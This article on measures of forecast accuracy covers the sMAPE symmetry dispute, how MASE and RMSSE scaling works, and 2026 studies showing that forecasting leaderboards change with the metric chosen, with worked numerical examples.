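Moss and colleagues scored forecasts with the CRPS after adding 1 to the forecast and observed counts and taking logs, and found that the ensemble consistently outperformed the individual models. When typical daily counts are 0 or 1, however, the added constant largely determines the score. A forecast of 0 when one case occurs has a log error of 0.69, about the same as a forecast of 10,000 when 20,000 occur. Adding 10 instead of 1 would reduce the first error to 0.10 but leave the second at 0.69.

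To further limit the influence of large numbers, CDC left out forecasts for the whole United States in the 2023–24 influenza season because national admissions are so much higher than those of any state. These forecasts would have dominated the average on the natural scale, but on the log scale each would have counted about as much as a forecast for a single state, so the difference in magnitude was no longer a strong reason to exclude them.

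## Forecasting competitions and benchmarks: the same forecasts under several measures

Epidemic forecasts all predict numbers of people, so it makes sense to add up their errors. But a forecasting competition may include a firm's sales in boxes, a wage index and a country's exports in dollars. An average of the errors on these series would depend on the units, as the RMSE rankings in the 1982 M-competition did.

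Competition organisers therefore looked for measures without units. The M-competition relied mainly on MAPE. Its successor M3, published in 2000, used both sMAPE and a median-based version of it, along with the median ratio of each method's error to that of a naive forecast. M4, a 2018 competition with 100,000 series, combined sMAPE with the mean absolute scaled error (MASE).

### The dispute over symmetry

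*Errors on percentage errors*, a post on the statistician Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, traces sMAPE to 1985, when Scott Armstrong observed that MAPE favours estimates below the actual value and proposed dividing the error by the average of the forecast and actual values instead. Spyros Makridakis proposed almost the same formula in 1993 and called it symmetric. Goodwin and Lawton objected in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error* (1999) that it treats positive and negative errors very unequally.

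The two sides had different comparisons in mind, as an error of 50 shows:

| Actual | Forecast | MAPE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 150 | 50% | 40% |
| 150 | 200 | 33% | 29% |

Makridakis swapped the forecast and the actual value, which changes MAPE but not sMAPE. Goodwin and Lawton kept the actual value fixed and compared equal errors above and below it, which changes only sMAPE.

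Neither comparison supports the common claim that MAPE penalises low forecasts more than high ones. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) made this mistake when they wrote that MAPE penalises positive errors more heavily. They defined an error as actual minus forecast, so a positive error means a low forecast. Hyndsight corrects this and suggests that they were probably thinking of a high forecast as a positive error. *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* (Buczyński, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim and attributes the asymmetry to the denominator. But dividing by the actual value penalises high forecasts more. If the forecast is 100, an actual value of 50 gives a MAPE of 100%, and an actual value of 150 gives 33%.

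The M3 paper defined sMAPE without absolute values in the denominator, and some M3 forecasts were negative although all the data were positive. Under that formula, a forecast of −90 for an actual value of 100 scores 3,800%, and a forecast of −110 scores −4,200%, which ranks better than a perfect forecast's 0%. A later version sums the absolute values of the forecast and the actual value in the denominator, and gives 200% for both forecasts. Hyndsight reports that no definition reproduced the published M3 results.

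### Scaling by a naive forecast's error

An older way to remove the units is to divide each error by the error of a naive forecast, such as the last observed value. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* tested measures on 90 annual and 101 quarterly economic series, and recommended the geometric mean of these ratios for tuning a model to a set of series. But the ratio is undefined when the naive forecast has no error, which happens with the last observed value whenever a series repeats it.

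Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* to avoid this problem. It uses one denominator for the whole series:

MASE = mean absolute error of the forecasts / mean absolute error of the naive forecast on past data

For seasonal monthly data, the naive forecast is usually the value 12 months earlier. The denominator is zero only if the naive forecast was right throughout the past data. The squared version, RMSSE, divides the root mean squared error of the forecasts by that of the naive forecast.

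MASE's denominator is fixed before the forecast period begins, so MASE targets the median, as absolute error does. RMSSE roughly targets the mean if each series has several forecasts to average. With only one forecast per series, the root of the squared error is the absolute error, so RMSSE would also target the median.

Scaling works well when the spread differs between series but is constant within each one. Suppose a firm's monthly sales vary independently by about 10% around a steady level. A forecaster who knows the level has an expected MASE of about 0.71, whether the firm sells 100 units a month or a million. The naive forecast does worse because its error includes the random variation of two months instead of one.

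MASE does not adjust for spread that grows with the level within a series. If the firm's sales averaged 200 units in the past and 1,000 in the forecast period, still with 10% variation, the same forecaster's MASE would be about 3.5. If sales had fallen to 40, it would be about 0.14. Fast-growing series therefore count for more in the average, and so do peak months within a series. A percentage or log criterion would give the same expected score in all three situations. For positive data, an analyst could also take logs before computing MASE.

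A very small denominator can distort MASE as badly as a small actual value distorts MAPE. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, compared 13 forecasting methods on data that included Danish electricity production. One of the 47 electricity series recorded hydropower in an area with almost none, and was zero apart from a single reading of 0.000001. Two neural networks predicted small positive amounts and got MASE values of 400 million and 60 million. This series raised their group averages by six orders of magnitude. Average ranks led to the same conclusion with or without it, though ranks do not show the size of the errors.

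M4's overall score is the average of a method's sMAPE and MASE, each divided by the benchmark's. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, calculated it for the ten best M4 entries and several other methods on 1,000 of the monthly series. FFORMA, a combination of standard methods that came second in M4, had an sMAPE of 7.82% against the benchmark's 9.22%, and a MASE of 0.889 against 1.092. The ratios are 0.848 and 0.814, and their average of 0.831 was the best score.

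The same four M4 entries led on both sMAPE and MASE. Further down, the order depended more on the measure. Shaub's entry ranked eighth of the 26 methods and variants on sMAPE but 15th on MASE. The scores were close, however, and its MASE was only 2% higher than the fifth-place method's.

### A seasonal process and a pooled average

Most of Ebrahim and El-Kotory's study uses simulated data. They compared classical methods with TimesFM-3, a neural network that Google trained on a large collection of time series so that it can forecast new ones without further training. They generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, each with 24, 48, 96 or 200 past observations, and forecast the next 12 values. Neither TimesFM-3 nor the classical methods were best throughout.

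One process is a monthly series whose seasonal pattern slowly drifts. The seasonal naive forecast ranks first under MAPE, but automatic ARIMA, which predicts a series from its own past values and errors, ranks first under MASE for series with 48 or more observations. Ebrahim and El-Kotory say that MAPE's asymmetry between high and low forecasts is enough to change the order.

Their MAPE table has a single figure per process, apparently an average over all four lengths. Averaging MASE in the same way makes the two measures comparable:

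| Method | MAPE | MASE, 24 obs. | MASE, 48 | MASE, 96 | MASE, 200 | Average MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 2.36% | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| TimesFM-3 | 2.80% | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.23 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.86% | 2.28 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.27 |
| Combination of three classical methods | 4.54% | 3.08 | 1.40 | 1.84 | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 4.99% | 3.60 | 1.72 | 2.41 | 1.09 | 2.20 |
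| Theta | 7.47% | 4.15 | 1.94 | 2.91 | 4.16 | 3.29 |

All six methods rank in the same order on MAPE and average MASE, and the ratio of the two measures is nearly constant across methods, between 2.26 and 2.30. The apparent reversal comes from the series with 24 observations. These cover only two years, and automatic ARIMA did not fit a seasonal model to any of them.

The asymmetry is also too small to explain the reversal. The better forecasts miss by 2% or 3%. A forecast that is too high by a factor of 1.03 has a MAPE of 3.0%, and one that is too low by the same factor has a MAPE of 2.9%, which is about 3% lower. Automatic ARIMA's MASE is 12% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's with 96 observations and 16% lower with 200.

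The other processes fit this explanation. MAPE is defined for eight of the nine, and for six of those it ranks all six methods in the same order as average MASE does. For one of the other two, the two measures rank different methods first, but the margin is well within the simulation's random error.

In another of the nine processes, the error variance rises after large shocks and then subsides, as in financial data, while the series stays near 100. Both measures again give the same order, with TimesFM-3 just ahead of automatic ARIMA (1.46% against 1.47% on MAPE). Since the level hardly changes, dividing by the actual value is almost the same as dividing by 100. A changing variance therefore does not by itself make percentage and absolute criteria disagree.

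### Products that sell nothing in most months

Rankings differ much more between measures for intermittent demand, which is zero in most periods. In the simulated version, a product sells in 30% of periods and averages 5 units in those periods, so mean demand is 1.5 units and median demand is zero. Every series contains zeros, so MAPE is undefined for all of them.

Kolassa (2026) notes in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* that sMAPE equals 200% whenever the actual value is zero. Ebrahim and El-Kotory make one exception, counting a forecast of exactly zero as perfect when nothing sells. Forecasting zero in every period would then give an sMAPE of 60%, because only the 30% of periods with sales score the maximum of 200%. Forecasting 0.001 units in every period would give almost 200%, even though the difference between the two forecasts has no practical meaning for a shop.

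This explains why the naive forecast, which repeats the last value and is therefore often exactly zero, had an sMAPE of about 85%, while TimesFM-3 had more than 190%. Ebrahim and El-Kotory call sMAPE uninformative here. MASE and RMSSE avoid the problem, but they reward different forecasts:

| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.67–0.72 | 0.79–0.83 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.68–0.78 | 0.77–0.81 |
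| TimesFM-3, average of its quantiles | 0.92–1.00 | 0.69–0.76 |
| Average of past demand | 0.92–0.98 | 0.69–0.74 |

The ranges cover the four series lengths. Both TimesFM-3 rows use the same predicted distribution and differ only in whether they report its median or its mean. The median does better on MASE and the mean on RMSSE, consistent with MASE targeting the median and RMSSE the mean. A shop that stocked according to the forecast with the best MASE would repeatedly run out of stock.

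### How much of a leaderboard depends on the measure

Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, studied monthly spending from January 2021 to July 2026 at their employer, Field Nation, which connects businesses with freelance technicians. The company's own forecasting method, the baseline here, takes the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent momentum. Islam and Mohammed compared it with up to 24 other methods, both on the market total and on 1,887 individual customers.

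For the total they used WAPE, the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of actual values. For the customers they used mainly RMSSE and also reported MASE.

| What the ranking covers | Measure | Rank of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Market total | WAPE | 2nd of 19 |
| Market total | RMSSE | 1st of 19 |
| Individual customers | RMSSE | 23rd of 25 |
| Individual customers | MASE | 22nd of 25 |
| Individual customers, weighted by spending | RMSSE | 20th of 25 |
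| Individual customers, same methods and dates as the total | RMSSE | 17th of 19 |

The baseline moves by one place when the measure changes and by 15 or more when the forecasts are for individual customers instead of the total. In a separate analysis of the total over 23 forecasts, the baseline ranked second on median WAPE and fifth on average RMSSE, so the choice of measure can matter somewhat more than it does in the table, though still much less than the switch to individual customers.

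Islam and Mohammed attribute the baseline's fall to aggregation. In a typical month, the total moves by 7% of its average level and the median customer's spending by 32%. Individual swings largely cancel out in the total, leaving a smooth seasonal series that almost any method can forecast. Even with the customers divided into only five groups by size, the baseline dropped to 14th of 19. The weighted ranking shows that the fall is not mainly due to small customers counting as much as large ones.

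They found the same pattern in public Walmart sales data from M5, the competition that followed M4. A similar baseline ranked first of seven methods on total sales and last on about 30,000 series for single products in single stores, on both RMSSE and MASE.

The measure affects the order of the other methods more. Among individual customers, the neural network DeepAR ranks first on RMSSE but fourth on MASE. An older version of TimesFM ranks first on MASE, although less than 1% separates the top four. Croston's method, which estimates average demand, falls from 13th on RMSSE to 17th on MASE, while Median-12 rises from 11th to eighth. One would expect these changes if RMSSE rewards means and MASE rewards medians. No method moves by more than six places.

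Two models can swap ranks when their errors are not scaled. LightGBM, a model built from decision trees, beats the baseline on two scaled measures, RMSSE (0.908 against 1.090) and MASE (1.002 against 1.216). But it did significantly worse than the baseline when Islam and Mohammed pooled the absolute errors of all customers without scaling them. MASE also uses absolute errors, so the likely reason is that large customers dominate the unscaled errors.

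Islam and Mohammed also describe a scaling mistake they made. They tested a rule that averages the three methods with the best record for each customer. It first appeared to do much worse than the baseline because they had divided its root mean squared error by the naive forecast's mean absolute error instead of its root mean squared error. That alone raises the score by 25% for normally distributed errors, and by more for spiky data. After they corrected the denominator, the rule closed 55% of the gap between always using the baseline and choosing the best method with hindsight.

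### Choosing a price model by MAPE

Researchers still use MAPE to select models. Buczyński and colleagues forecast the prices of 357 second-hand devices, mostly phones and laptops, from daily listings in Poland, and used MAPE to choose both the settings of each model and the best model overall. They used it because business staff find percentages easy to interpret, and because a percentage error means the same for a phone at 300 zloty as for a laptop at 6,000. They excluded listings below 300 zloty, so no actual values were near zero.

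The ranking nevertheless depends on this choice. These are five of their 11 models, scored on the price 90 days ahead:

| Model | MAPE | sMAPE | RMSE (zloty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-HiTS | 7.13% | 7.29% | 419 |
| N-BEATS | 7.13% | 7.31% | 423 |
| PatchTST | 8.29% | 8.23% | 375 |
| Naive | 8.94% | 8.66% | 401 |
| TCN | 9.39% | 9.45% | 393 |

N-HiTS, a neural network, has the lowest MAPE of the 11 models but ranks sixth on RMSE, where PatchTST comes first and TCN second. RMSE gives more weight to expensive laptops and to occasional large errors.

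Comparing a model's MAPE with its sMAPE shows whether its forecasts tend to be too low or too high. For a single forecast, sMAPE is higher than MAPE only if the forecast is too low. N-HiTS has a higher sMAPE than MAPE, so its low forecasts outweigh its high ones. The naive forecast tends to be too high because it repeats today's price, while used devices lose value. N-HiTS also ranks first on sMAPE, which penalizes low forecasts more heavily, so MAPE's smaller penalty for them does not explain the model's lead.

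The winner is clearer when the scores cover every day of the year, because N-BEATS, another neural network, has the lowest MAPE, sMAPE and RMSE. Buczyński and colleagues report that its MAPE is 43% lower than that of the best classical method, and its RMSE is about 40% lower. The runner-up still depends on the measure, since Theta ranks second on MAPE but ninth on RMSE.

MAPE's bias toward low forecasts may suit this business, which rents out devices by subscription and loses money when they depreciate faster than forecast. But the bias is small at this level of accuracy. N-BEATS has a MAPE of 12.7% for the price exactly one year ahead. If that were the lowest achievable MAPE and errors were lognormal, the forecast that minimizes expected MAPE would be only about 2.5% below the median.
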